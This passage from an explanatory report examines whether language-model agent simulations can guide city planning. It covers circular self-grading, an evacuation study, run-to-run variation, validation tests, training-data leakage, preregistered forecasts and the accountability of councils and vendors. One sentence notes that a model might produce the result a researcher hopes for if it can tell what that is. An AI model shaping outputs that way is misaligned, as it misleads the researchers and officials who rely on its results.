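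The new method scored highest on both measures in both districts, but the gains differed greatly. In Beijing the formula score nearly doubled, while the living score rose by only 0.11 points. The formula score is easy to raise because the planner has access to the score while editing and can undo any change that lowers it. The team also ran the planner five times and kept the plan with the highest formula score, and gave the rival language-model method the same five attempts.

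The living score is harder to interpret. Simulating one day of life uses about 60 million tokens, so the team ran the simulation only once for each plan. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the 0.11-point difference is due to chance. The average simulated trip in Beijing was also under 450 metres. Most people who work in a city of more than 20 million travel farther than that, so a plan that suits the simulated residents may do little for real commuters.

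### The circularity problem

If one model proposes a plan, plays the people who live in it and then grades it, a mistaken belief in the model can affect all three steps without causing any visible disagreement. Suppose a council can build either a park or a clinic on an empty plot. Real residents would give the district 2.5 points out of 5 with the park and 3 with the clinic. The model overrates parks by one point and judges clinics correctly:

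| | Real residents | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Clinic | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The model proposes the park, simulates residents who enjoy it, and scores the result at 3.5. The council reads that the park beats the clinic by half a point, when it actually loses by half a point. Simulating 10,000 residents instead of 300 would not correct the error, because they all share the model's belief, but it would make the wrong answer look more certain.

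The systems above are exposed to this problem to different degrees:

| System | What proposes | What scores | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLight and CoLLMLight | A language model | A conventional traffic simulator | Fixed timetables, Max-Pressure, reinforcement learning |
| Negotiated land use | GPT-4V | Distance formulas, partly based on needs listed by GPT-3.5 | Professional planners, reinforcement learning, random plans and others |
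| Living and planning in cycles | GPT-5.4-mini | Distance formulas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also plays the residents | The original plan, random changes, reinforcement learning, negotiation and others |

Signal controllers largely avoid this problem. Persuasive text from a language model cannot shorten the queues that CityFlow reports, although the simulator may have faults of its own. Land-use planning is more exposed, and Ni and colleagues propose several safeguards.

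The formula score does not depend on a language model's opinion of the finished plan, so a planner that overrated parks could not make a distant school count as near. But the formula covers only distances, and part of it uses needs that a language model listed. *CityPlanner*, an agent that learns from a program's scores, extends this approach with separate rewards for drafting and refining a plan. It has the same limit, because a program can check only what someone has defined.

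Another safeguard is to use one model to draw the plan and a different one to play the residents, which would catch a quirk peculiar to either model. This is less useful against assumptions that both models learned from the same planning textbooks and websites, such as the idea that people always want more shade and small social spaces. The safeguard also doesn't cover the grading, because the model that plays the residents also grades their days.

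Three researchers from the project also read the simulated days of 50 residents and graded them by the same criteria, and the model agreed with them 86 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model grades a written day sensibly, but it is no evidence that the day is realistic. In the example above, a human reading about a resident's lovely afternoon in the park would also give a high mark.

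When Ni and colleagues attached the comments to the wrong places or switched off the simulated living, the plans got worse. The planner therefore does use the comments, and repeated editing alone does not explain the gains. But this test does not show that the comments are accurate, because a planner that followed mistaken comments would also pass it.

None of these checks involves real residents of the districts. A simple test would be to ask a few hundred of them to grade their neighbourhood as it is now and compare the average with the simulated 2.57. If the two differ widely, or if real residents complain about different places, the rest of the loop is not worth running. Ni and colleagues list calibration against surveys as future work and say that practical use would require professional planners, public deliberation and validation by the affected communities.

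### Planning an evacuation at Carnegie Mellon

AgentSociety's policy experiments ended with a comparison on paper, but a project at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh changed how an institution works. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) describe the project in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* They worked with the university's emergency managers from May 2024 to August 2025 and eventually simulated an evacuation of the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the final version, decides where each person wants to go and what messages they send. Fixed rules move the people and keep them from colliding.

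The simulation went through five versions:

| Version | Agents | What it simulated | The managers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students sharing messages about a lockdown | They doubted that anyone could check it. |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | They listed what was missing, such as aisles, disabled people and volunteer coordinators. |
| 3 | 3,000 | The stadium with those details added | They used recordings to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony. |
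| 4 | Nearly 13,000 | Families added, matching the real attendance | They accepted its ordinary, non-emergency exit as realistic. |
| 5 | Nearly 13,000 | Severe weather and bomb threats, with different exits and procedures | They adopted two of three proposals. |

The researchers based the families in version 4 on what they saw at the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the people there were relatives or friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The earlier versions had only students, each leaving independently. Nobody had mentioned families in the first interviews, but one manager had pointed out that they were missing after seeing a simulation without them. The researchers repeatedly found that managers mentioned much of what they knew only after seeing errors in a simulation.

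The last version produced three proposals:

- Open an unused exit at the north-west corner of the stadium. In the severe-weather simulation, this cut the time for 80 per cent of people to leave by 23 per cent.
- Train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is in one part of the stadium.
- Use different evacuation procedures for different types of emergency, and teach them in training.

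The managers adopted the second and third proposals. The exit went to a formal feasibility review, as any change to the building would. The 23 per cent gain was for the exit, which the university had not yet accepted, and the researchers report no comparable figure for the two proposals it adopted. Moving coordinators to other positions, which the managers had first considered, made little difference to evacuation time in the simulation.

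The managers trusted the simulation mainly because they could check its results themselves. People normally take about 20 minutes to leave the ceremony, and the simulated crowd took about as long. One manager said that this match gave them "some baseline trust". They had rejected the first version because they couldn't check it in this way, since much of the communication in an emergency happens in private channels that they can't see. The managers could also propose changes to test. One suggested a further exit behind the stage, which the researchers tested and the team dropped because it worked less well than the north-west exit.

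This was a sensible way to build trust, but the 20-minute match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had watched the 2025 ceremony and redesigned the simulation before the managers judged that it matched. Predicting the next ceremony would be a stricter test. An ordinary exit also shows little about how people would behave after a bomb threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed behaviour under a real threat and did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. They also warn that growing trust can lead people to overlook a model's errors.

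The three proposals differ in how easily the university could check them without the simulator. The exit is the easiest to check, because staff could open it at the end of an ordinary ceremony and time the crowd. Engineers could also run a conventional crowd model, since much of the effect probably comes from the shape of the stadium. Li and colleagues did not compare their simulation with such a model. A drill could show whether trained coordinators direct distant groups better, though the volunteers would know that they are safe. Separate procedures for storms and bomb threats are the hardest to test because real cases are rare, but experienced managers can judge them and might well have recommended them without the simulation.

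Li and colleagues think that simulations like theirs are most likely to be worth the effort when people can observe a recurring baseline, control the things they might change and discuss the results in practical terms. They suggest recurring transit disruptions, hospital staffing and regular public events as other candidates, and expect more difficulty with long-term climate adaptation or online misinformation. Planning bus services for the crowds after football matches would fit these conditions well, but rezoning a district would not, because it happens once and its effects take decades to appear.

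## Repeatability, validity and what a simulated result can show

A city that rezones a district may wait decades to learn whether a simulated forecast was right, so it has to judge the simulator's reliability and validity beforehand. A simulator is *reliable* if the same set-up gives the same answer each time, and *valid* if it gives the right answer for the right reason.

A simulator can be reliable and still be wrong. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which defends using language models to simulate research subjects, describes tests with a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and wins that many points. A player who picks exactly one less than the opponent wins 20 extra points. The models picked 19 or 20 almost every time, while people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17. Repeating the test would not have corrected this difference, because the models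 would have kept picking the same numbers.

A valid simulator must produce the right result for the right reasons, because errors can cancel out. A simulator that gives too many residents a car but has each owner drive too little may match current traffic, yet mispredict the effect of higher parking charges, which affect only car owners.

### Answers that change from run to run

A language model usually picks its words partly at random. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) note in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* that identical prompts can produce different replies even within one session. In a simulated city, these differences can spread, because an agent who leaves home ten minutes later may miss a bus and meet different people.

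Santos and colleagues ran AgentSociety and CitySim three times in each city. In Paris, both simulators got trip durations wrong by about 24 minutes on average, but their repeatability differed. AgentSociety's error varied by only a quarter of a minute between runs, while CitySim's varied by 19 minutes, so a user who ran CitySim once could have seen a small error or a very large one.

This variation matters when a planner compares two policies. Suppose the number of simulated drivers has a standard deviation of 200 across identical runs. A planner runs the simulation once without a toll and once with it, and finds 300 fewer drivers with the toll. The difference between two runs without a toll would have a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 280, so the drop could easily be chance. With ten runs of each policy, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 200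 × √(2/10), or about 90, and a drop of 300 would be hard to explain by chance. At the GPT-4o-mini prices quoted earlier, those twenty runs would cost about $2,600 to $4,100 with 500 residents and $5.2 million to $8.2 million with a million.

Conventional simulators can solve this problem with less computation, because the modeller fixes the random numbers so that the two runs differ only in the toll. But companies that host language models rarely guarantee identical replies, even with the same settings. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, warns that researchers who rely on such simulations can easily overinterpret noise.

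Many researchers don't repeat their runs at all. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies and found that most relied on a single run, which they link to cost. In their example, 100 agents each interact ten times in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 on GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (Larooij and Törnberg give half a million dollars for the larger bill, but their own prices imply $100,000.)

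Rewording a prompt can change the answer too. According to Anthis and colleagues, a model asked to confirm that eating out is a better plan than seeing a film may agree, then agree with the opposite when the user swaps the two. Taillandier and colleagues describe puzzles about a character's beliefs that models solved more often when the question used "think" than when it used "look". The simulated Chinese households also spent very differently when the prompts were in English rather than Chinese.

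Switching language models can also change the result, as the reruns of EconAgent's economy showed. A planning office could therefore write several equally reasonable versions of its prompts, run them on two or three models and publish the full range of results. If a toll deters 300 drivers with one wording and 2,000 with another, the office should report both numbers.

### Models and software that outsiders cannot rerun

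Companies that host models may update them under the same name, and they eventually withdraw old versions. OpenAI shut down its older GPT-3 models in January 2024, for example, so nobody can exactly repeat an experiment that used them. Open models avoid this problem because a modeller can keep a copy. Santos and colleagues used one, Qwen-2.5-32B. The original CitySim ran on GPT-4o-mini, which outsiders can use only while OpenAI offers it.

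Private software also makes simulations hard to repeat. Nobody outside the company can rerun the original CitySim, since its code is not public. AgentSociety's code is open, but Santos and colleagues found that it relies on a partly closed traffic program, so they wrote their own version for car trips. The original AgentSociety also did not log its prompts and replies, or the order in which its modules ran.

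For outsiders to be able to check a simulated result, a city would need to keep:

- the exact version of the language model, or a copy if the model is open, with the settings that control randomness
- the versions of the program, the map and the personas
- every prompt and reply, including replies in the wrong format and the actions that replaced them
- every place an agent visited, with its type and the need or plan behind the trip
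- the results of every run, including those that the team did not use.

Santos and colleagues built a version of AgentSociety that records much of this. It also saves the simulation's state regularly, so a run lasting days can resume after a crash. Storage is not a serious problem. A test with 500 agents used between 0.8 and 1 billion tokens, roughly 3 to 4 gigabytes of plain text, and a million residents would produce 6 to 8 terabytes. But nobody could read that much, so auditors would have to check a sample.

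### From looking plausible to predicting a policy's effect

Evidence of validity ranges from weak to strong. These tests run roughly from the easiest to the one that matters most for policy:

1. *Looks plausible.* Readers find the simulated days believable.
2. *Matches totals.* The number of drivers or the average trip length agrees with measurements.
3. *Matches individual behaviour.* An agent modelled on a particular person does what that person does.
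4. *Predicts unseen data.* The output agrees with measurements that the developers did not use to build or adjust the simulator.
5. *Predicts the effect of a change.* The simulator forecasts how much behaviour will differ because of a policy.

A simulator can pass one test and fail another. Suppose 6,000 of a town's 10,000 commuters drive, and a simulator puts 6,000 agents in cars but picks them at random. The total is correct, but the simulator is right about only about 5,200 people (3,600 drivers and 1,600 non-drivers). This might be good enough for estimating the town's exhaust fumes, but not for planning parking in one district.

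Believable agents can also form an unrealistic population. Taillandier and colleagues write that this can happen because agents become more like an average person, forget their instructions or change over long runs, and in many simulations have information that real people would not.

The table shows the hardest test for which each platform has published results:

| Platform | Hardest test with published results | Outcome |
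|---|---|---|
| UGI | None | The preprint gives no scores for simulated residents. |
| Smallville | Looks plausible | People judged how believable the residents were, with no real village for comparison. |
| GATSim | Looks plausible | A language model rated the agents about as realistic as volunteers playing the same roles. |
| OpenCity | Matches totals | Trips between zones overlapped with real data more than those of older models in five of six cities. |
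| CitySim | Matches totals | The developers found a good match with hourly travel in Tokyo, but a rebuilt version did badly on lengths of stay in Paris and Shanghai. |
| GenWorld | Matches totals | Ages and genders matched the census, but the median commute was twice as long as the real one. |
| CityReal | Matches individual behaviour | It predicted people's answers about well-being slightly less well than a standard statistical method. |
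| CityBehavEx | Predicts unseen data, in part | On the other half of the people in its datasets, trip lengths were wrong by 1 to 7 km. |
| AgentSociety | Predicts the effect of a change, direction only | Simulated payments changed spending and depression in the same direction as a real trial. |

AgentSociety's place in the table shows that passing a loose version of a hard test proves little. Its agents reacted to extra money in the right direction but got the length of ordinary trips badly wrong. None of the results in the table concerns the size of a policy's effect. The best evidence on size comes from Park and colleagues' simulated survey participants, which were not placed in a simulated city and exaggerated the effects of psychology experiments several times over.

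### The yardstick for ordinary traffic models

Traffic modellers have a routine way to check totals. They count the vehicles on a road for an hour and compare the count with the model, using the *GEH statistic*, named after Geoffrey E. Havers, who devised it in London in the 1970s:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

M is the modelled flow and C is the count. If the count is 1,000 vehicles, a modelled flow of 1,100 gives a GEH of √(2 × 10,000 / 2,100), or about 3.1, and a modelled flow of 1,200 gives √(2 × 40,000 / 2,200), or about 6.0. The usual British threshold is a GEH below 5 on more than 85 per cent of the roads checked, so only the road with 1,100 modelled vehicles passes.

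The formula allows larger percentage errors on quiet roads, where traffic varies more from day to day. A model with 150 vehicles on a road that carries 100 has a GEH of 4.5 and passes. A model with 10,500 vehicles on a motorway that carries 10,000 only just passes, at 4.9. The counts are also uncertain. According to the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling*, the current British guidance, a one-day manual count of heavy vehicles has a margin of error of 28 per cent.

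The guidance warns modellers not to treat its validation standards as a pass mark, because a model may meet them and still be unsuitable for a particular purpose, or miss them and still be usable. The Department's test is whether the output supports robust conclusions. It recommends varying the weaker parts of a model to check whether the case for a scheme still holds.

The Department for Transport also separates calibration, which is any adjustment that brings a model closer to the data, from validation, which is a comparison with independent data. Under its guidance, if a model can meet the standards only through significant changes to its original table of trips, modellers should limit the changes and report a lower standard of validation. By these definitions, CityReal's close match with Japan's time-use survey is calibration.

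Researchers could run the same test on simulators built on language models, since their engines put vehicles on particular roads. Santos and colleagues compared the lengths, times and destinations of trips instead, so their results can't be used to calculate a GEH. AgentSociety would probably do badly, because its trips are kilometres too long and would put extra cars on many roads.

### Why matching today's traffic cannot settle a forecast

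Matching the present doesn't guarantee that a simulator can predict the effect of a policy, as a small example shows. The case for testing policies in a simulator assumes that it does.

Of a town's 10,000 commuters, 6,000 drive. Two modellers describe their choice with a *logit model*, a standard formula for choosing between options:

share who drive = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × toll))

Here a stands for everything that makes driving attractive today, and b is the sensitivity to price. There is no toll yet, so b has no effect, and both modellers match the 6,000 drivers exactly by setting a to 0.405. One assumes a price sensitivity of 0.02 per dollar and the other 0.10. The town then considers a $9 toll:

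| Price sensitivity (per dollar) | Drivers today | Drivers with a $9 toll | Drivers who stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6,000 | 5,560 | 440 |
| 0.10 | 6,000 | 3,790 | 2,210 |

If the town needs 1,000 fewer cars to clear the queue at its bridge, one model predicts that the toll will remove too few cars, and the other predicts that it will remove more than twice as many as necessary. Counting today's commuters more carefully would not show which model is right, because both already match the count.

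A past change in price would help the town choose between the models. If the cost of parking had once risen by $2, and drivers react to parking charges as they do to tolls, one model would imply about 5,900 drivers after the rise and the other about 5,510. The town could detect that difference, provided that nothing else affected driving at the time.

A simulator built on a language model has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the simulator has no setting for price sensitivity. Its agents' reactions to a toll depend on the model and the prompt. Planners can still measure the sensitivity by adding a toll and counting the agents who stop driving. If a $9 toll cuts the number of drivers from 6,000 to 5,000, the implied value of b is about 0.045, which the planners can compare with estimates from real tolls. They could then repeat the measurement with different prompts. If three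 reasonable wordings gave 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the town would have learned very little about the toll from the simulator.

### The critics' case

Larooij and Törnberg chose their 35 studies from 209 search results and the reference lists of relevant papers. Each study had to aim to reproduce human social behaviour using several language-model agents that influence one another. Fifteen studies relied only on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. Some studies used a language model as the judge.

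About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models. But the comparison often didn't test what the simulation was meant to study. For example, checking whether agents' posts read like real ones shows little about how a social network's algorithm affects its users. Larooij and Törnberg ask for *operational validity*, meaning that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose. A city simulator might have it for planning evening bus services but not for forecasting house prices.

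Older agent-based models had similar trouble. Larooij and Törnberg recall that researchers could almost never replicate them and that some published findings turned out to be software bugs. A recent example of such a bug sent AgentSociety's hungry agents to unrelated places. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make the problem worse. A simple model such as Schelling's is useful because readers can follow how it produces its result, and a detailed model is useful if it fits the data. Simulations built on language models currently offer neither advantage.

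One person classified all the studies in the review, and its search dates from March 2025. The review includes Smallville and S³ but none of the platforms for simulating real cities, so it is only indirect evidence about those platforms. However, later tests of two of them, AgentSociety and CitySim, fit its main finding, since both produced sensible daily plans but unrealistic trips.

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, make a more fundamental criticism. They argue that language-model agents would be a poor tool for explaining society even if developers solved technical faults such as made-up facts and bias. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads:

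share of people who adopt this year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of people who already have the product, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. If p is 0.01, q is 0.15 and a fifth of people already have the product, 3.2 per cent of the population adopt it this year. If q doubles, the figure rises to 5.6 per cent, so a modeller can see exactly how much word of mouth contributes.

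Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell then imagine replacing the formula with 100 talking agents, including an enthusiast and a cautious traditionalist, and meet five difficulties:

- A conversation takes minutes, but each step of the model covers a year. The modeller must either let one chat stand for a year of influence or pay for an enormous number of chats.
- Agents left alone drift into small talk. If the modeller tells them to discuss only the product, the conversation is no longer spontaneous.
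- A rule such as "buy after seeing six advertisements" would produce clear decisions, but it would make the conversations pointless.
- The traditionalist has to stay in character and also change his mind believably over the years.
- The final curve is hard to explain. If the product spreads too fast, no single number corresponds to word of mouth, so the modeller has to rewrite prompts and hope.

This argument applies better to some urban questions than to others. People decide how to get to work in minutes, so simulating a morning involves no mismatch of time scales. The question of whether a district will switch to electric cars over fifteen years is much closer to the Bass example. The argument also concerns explanation more than forecasting, since a forecaster may accept a model that nobody understands if its predictions stay accurate. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell themselves rate language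 models as weak for explanation and mixed for prediction.

The fifth difficulty seems less severe than they suggest. A modeller can change one fact in the prompt, such as the toll, and measure how the agents respond, much as a psychologist experiments on people without understanding their brains. This method takes many runs, and it shows what the agents react to but not why.

### What defenders say simulations are good for

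Anthis and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but think researchers can overcome the problems. The problems they list are too little diversity, bias, answers shaped to please the user, mechanisms unlike those of human thought, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. For now they recommend using simulated people in pilot studies, to try out a questionnaire or experiment before paying human participants, and in exploration, where a false lead does little harm. They place studies that researchers could not run on people, such as large-scale policy experiments, among the most difficult applications. Testing a toll on a whole simulated city is a study of this kind.

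The best evidence for such simulations comes from Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who used language models to predict the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After an adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.91 with the measured ones. Ordinary people who made the same predictions reached 0.84, and experts did about as well as GPT-4 where their forecasts were available. GPT-3.5 reached 0.82, while two versions of GPT-3 scored 0.25 and −0.09.

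These results support using models to rank options more than to estimate the size of an effect. Predicted effects can correlate perfectly with real ones even if every prediction is five times too large. Ranking works best when the options are similar, because any error is likely to affect them all in the same way. A simulator that exaggerates reactions to price could still put a $3, a $6 and a $9 toll in the right order by the number of drivers they deter. It could easily be wrong about whether the $9 toll deters more drivers than free buses, because its errors about tolls and buses may differ. If one model proposes, simulates and grades the options, its biases can also determine the ranking.

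The evidence also comes from a simpler setup than a simulated city. The prompts asked the model to predict how people would respond to messages, with no map, memory or conversation between agents. Anthis and colleagues suggest that researchers consider moving towards asking a model for an expert forecast instead of telling it to be a person. A city could ask for such a forecast about its toll in an afternoon, and an elaborate simulator would need to beat that forecast to justify its cost.

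Many critics also accept using simulations for exploration. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that simulations may be most productive early in developing a theory. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell recommend them for mock negotiations, training and trying out design ideas. Taillandier and colleagues favour using language models for hypothesis generation and training games, but consider them unsuitable for precise forecasts of a policy's impact.

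Exploration also risks what Taillandier and colleagues describe as false negatives. Simulated residents tend to be too mild, so they may never start the riot or boycott that a planner should worry about. If they object to a bus cut, the objection is worth checking with passengers, which takes only a few conversations even if it proves mistaken, but a planner learns almost nothing from a simulation in which no one objects.

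### Why tests on past events leak

The obvious way to check a forecast is to simulate a past change and compare the result with the records, as the Greensboro team did. This test is weaker with a language model because the model's training data may already include the outcome, a problem researchers call *data leakage*.

New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak hours in January 2025. A model trained later may have learned from newspaper reports how traffic changed. If its simulated drivers respond realistically, the model may only be reproducing those reports. Removing the city's name from the prompt doesn't solve this, because the model could still identify the city from the price and the layout of the island.

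Leakage can happen even when the training data contain no report of the event itself. Larooij and Törnberg point out that models are also trained on the scientific literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from agents' interactions may just repeat a published finding. Developers who know how many drivers gave up can also leak that result by rewording their prompts until the simulator reproduces it.

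A modeller can look for signs of leakage by changing the facts of the scenario. If the simulated toll rises from $9 to $30 and the number of drivers barely changes, the agents may be reproducing a remembered result, although they may also be insensitive to price.

Another option is to use an open model released before the event. Qwen-2.5-32B, which Santos and colleagues used, was released in 2024, before New York's toll began. Its training data may include official forecasts of the toll's effect, but the city's planners had those forecasts too, and a fair comparison would show whether the simulator improved on them.

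### A clean test

The most convincing test uses a change that has not happened yet. Suppose the town from the earlier example has announced its $9 toll:

1. The modellers choose language models that finished training before any results could exist, including the models that wrote the personas. They block access to the web.
2. They freeze the code, map and prompts, and decide how many runs to make.
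3. They write down the forecast as numbers with a range, such as 5,560 drivers, give or take 200, in the toll's third month. They say which traffic counts will decide the matter.
4. They add rival forecasts from local experts, a conventional traffic model, a language model that simply receives the question, and the assumption that nothing changes.
5. They deposit all this in a public registry with a date stamp before the toll begins.
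6. They count drivers in the town and in a similar town without a toll, and publish the comparison whatever it shows.

The second town is needed because fuel prices or the weather may also change driving. Suppose the number of drivers falls from 6,000 to 5,200 in the town with the toll, and from 6,000 to 5,800 in the other. The toll's effect is then a fall of about 600 drivers, so a forecast of no effect would be off by 600. A simulator that forecast a fall of 440 would be off by only 160, but one that forecast a fall of 2,210 would be off by 1,610, which is worse than forecasting no effect. One success could be luck, so a simulator would need to pass several such tests before a city relied on it.

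Anthis and colleagues, who reviewed work available by the end of May 2025, found three studies that tested simulated people on data the models could not have seen. Only Hewitt's study also compared the models with human forecasters. Anthis and colleagues had not yet seen anyone register a simulation's predictions in advance, and they encouraged researchers to do so. Such studies predict survey participants' answers, which is easier than predicting traffic after a toll.

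The city and economic simulations that came closest to testing a real change used events from before their language models finished training. AgentSociety simulated a 2019 hurricane, EconAgent the 2020 pandemic, and the household study a 2018 Chinese tax cut. The stadium evacuation at Carnegie Mellon would suit a clean test well, because the graduation ceremony happens every year and the team could register its forecast a month ahead.

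### What newer models can and cannot fix

Some faults should shrink as models improve. Newer models, for example, are less likely to reply in the wrong format. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in Hewitt's experiments shows how large the gains can be. Cheaper models also make repeated runs affordable, if modellers spend the savings on those runs and not on simulating more residents.

Progress in imitating people is less certain. In a July 2025 university news article (Stanford, 2025), Anthis suggested that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. But Park and colleagues' agents still had the same faults when run on the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. Anthis and colleagues add that a model might produce the result a researcher hopes for if it can tell what that result is.

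A better language model cannot fix problems elsewhere in the simulator, such as a street market missing from the map or prompts that nobody saved. It also cannot determine from traffic counts taken before there was a toll how sensitive the town's drivers are to price, although it may make a better guess from text about other towns.

Leakage will get worse because each new model is trained on more recent news. A town that wants to test a simulator on its own toll has one good opportunity, before the toll begins. After that, it would need an archived model whose training data predates the toll.

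## Who checks the simulator and who answers for its use

Few cities can run a clean test before every decision, and many decisions don't need one. How much checking a simulator needs depends on how the city uses the result. Suppose a town council wants a bus route to stop running at 9 p.m. instead of midnight. About 400 people ride it after 9 p.m. on a typical night.

### Four uses of the same simulator

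The planners might first use a simulator to explore ideas, for example by simulating an evening without the late buses and reading what the agents do. One agent, a hospital cleaner whose shift ends at 22:30, can't get home, so a planner phones the hospital to ask how many staff finish at that time. If nobody does, the planner has lost only the time the call took. The planners mainly have to remember that a lack of objections from the agents doesn't mean residents would approve, since simulated residents often react more mildly than real ones.

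The stakes are higher if the result informs the decision. Suppose the council will cut the service if fewer than 50 people would be left without a way home, and the simulator forecasts 30. If its earlier forecasts of similar cuts were off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the real number could be anywhere from 15 to 60, so the forecast can't show whether it is below 50. Without a record of past forecasts, nobody would know how wide the range should be. The council therefore needs results from the harder tests of validity and a comparison with the cheapest alternative, which here is sending a member of staff to ride the bus for a week and ask passengers how else they would get home.

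A council may also use the simulator after it has decided, to justify the bus cut at a public meeting. If ten reasonable versions of the prompts give between 15 and 90 stranded passengers, the press office can quote only the 15, which is a real result. To guard against this, the council would have to publish all ten results with their dates and ask someone outside the department to review them. It should also say which result would have made it keep the buses. If no result would have, the simulation played no part in the decision, and the council should instead explain that it made the cut because it needed the money.

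Finally, the town could let software act on the forecasts. Each afternoon the program predicts demand and cancels the late buses it expects to be nearly empty. If it is right on 95 per cent of nights, it is wrong on about 18 nights a year, and nobody reads the forecast before passengers are standing at the stop. Mistaken cancellations also go unrecorded, because a cancelled bus has no passenger count. Before allowing cancellations, the town could run the program for several months and compare its choices with the real passenger numbers. It would still need limits that the program can't change, such as a last bus that always runs, and a controller who can overrule the program.

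An office that bought a simulator for brainstorming can easily end up using it to produce a number for the mayor's speech. That use requires more checking than brainstorming does.

### What could go wrong

Xu and colleagues end their UGI preprint with a discussion of open challenges: complicated urban problems, large cities, the openness of the platform and a community of developers. By openness they mean that users can change the map or invent a city, not that outsiders can check a result. The discussion does not cover privacy or who answers for a wrong forecast, and the abstract of their 2026 version mentions neither.

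Even a perfect forecast of what residents would say could not replace asking them. People at a public meeting can bargain, change their minds and hold councillors to a promise. They also learn about a proposed cut while they can still oppose it. Simulated residents cost less than public meetings, so a council may be tempted to use them instead.

Public consultations are biased too, because evening meetings exclude people who work evenings, such as some hospital cleaners. Simulating these residents can raise problems that a meeting would miss, which is a good reason to use agents as well as meetings. But people who rarely attend meetings often leave little data too, so the agents representing them are probably among the less accurate. Planners can avoid relying on those agents' accuracy by using the simulation only to decide which residents to visit.

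Reports also need to distinguish simulated residents from real ones. *AI is helping design cities. How should urban planners proceed?* (Northeastern Global News, August 2026) quotes the physicist Esteban Moro praising a study in which AI agents represented the residents of two Beijing neighbourhoods. He says the study improved "participant satisfaction and inclusion" and calls it an example of AI helping communities to participate. The description fits Zhou and Jin's land-use experiment, whose satisfaction scores depended on needs that a language model had listed. If that is the study he means, no resident of either district took part, and a councillor reading the article could easily miss this.

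Officials may also trust an explanation because it reads well. A conventional model might report that 30 people would be stranded. A simulated resident in a language-model platform might also say she would walk home because the road is well lit and she could use the exercise. Her explanation makes the result more convincing but adds no evidence, because the model made up both the walk and the reason for it.

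Explanations are still useful to someone who can check them. A hospital manager might know that nobody walks along that road at night, just as emergency managers at Carnegie Mellon noticed that families were missing from a simulated evacuation. An official who doesn't know the area can't check them this way, but a council could ask its analyst for a second set of runs, using equally reasonable prompts that lead to the opposite result. If the agents' explanations in those runs sound just as sensible, the council learns that such explanations deserve little weight.

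Vendors often keep their models closed to protect their investment, and they can argue that a city only needs the output. A council can compare a closed simulator's trips with its own counts, but this will often reveal that something is wrong without explaining why. Comparison with real data showed that AgentSociety's trips were too long, but Santos and colleagues could trace hungry agents' odd destinations to a software fault because they had the code. With a closed product, the city depends on the vendor to find and disclose such faults. A contract could instead give an independent auditor access to the code under a confidentiality agreement.

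The data behind the simulated residents raise a separate problem, because someone who shares a phone's location with a weather app has not agreed to help a council plan its bus cuts. Vendors' argument that simulated people are invented, so no real person appears in the results, works for ordinary commuters but not for people with rare habits. If only one household in a village makes three trips a week to a dialysis clinic, an invented household with the same trips points to the real one. A vendor can delete such patterns, but then the simulation leaves out some of the people whom a bus cut would hurt most.

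Language models can also infer things people never shared. In S³, the simulated social network, models predicted users' gender, age and occupation from their posts. The National Academies' *Managing Sensitive Shared Mobility Data* (2025) advises US public agencies to have policies and procedures for protecting mobility data that someone could link to an individual.

### Portland and Replica

Portland, Oregon, faced several of these problems with an earlier kind of simulated population. In December 2018 the city council unanimously approved a one-year pilot of Replica, a product of Sidewalk Labs, which was owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Templeton (2018) reported in *SimCity In Stumptown* that the city, the transit agency TriMet and the regional government, Metro, would together pay $457,300. Replica combined phone location data with census data to create 2.3 million synthetic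 residents and their trips. Planners had much the same hopes for it as UGI's developers have for their agents. Metro's latest travel survey dated from 2011 and covered 6,450 households, whereas Replica was to provide new data every three months.

The council hardly discussed the purchase. The agreement was on a list of items that the council approves without discussion until a member of the public asked to have it removed. Officials admitted that they didn't fully know where the phone data came from. Documents filed with the council listed Android phones and Google apps as sources, but a Sidewalk Labs spokesman said that Google was not one. The company said that it received no personal identifiers, that its suppliers let phone users opt out, and that it removed any synthetic person whose travel pattern was too unusual. According to *Update on data privacy and information protection for e-scooters*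 (Sherman, 2020), the council adopted a resolution on privacy principles for city bureaus only in June 2019.

By August 2020, Metro had decided that Replica did not meet its acceptance criteria for the product. BikePortland's *Metro terminates 'smart city' data project meant to help count bikes* (2021) reports that Replica proposed changing the criteria. Eliot Rose, a technology strategist at Metro, answered that Metro would then be unable to rely on the product for data on cycling and walking, for its own travel model or for detailed analyses of equity. Metro had joined the project for these uses. Replica said that Metro had supplied too little data, namely seven bicycle sensors and pedestrian counts that covered two hours a day at each location. Seven sensors is about one for every 330,000 people in the region.

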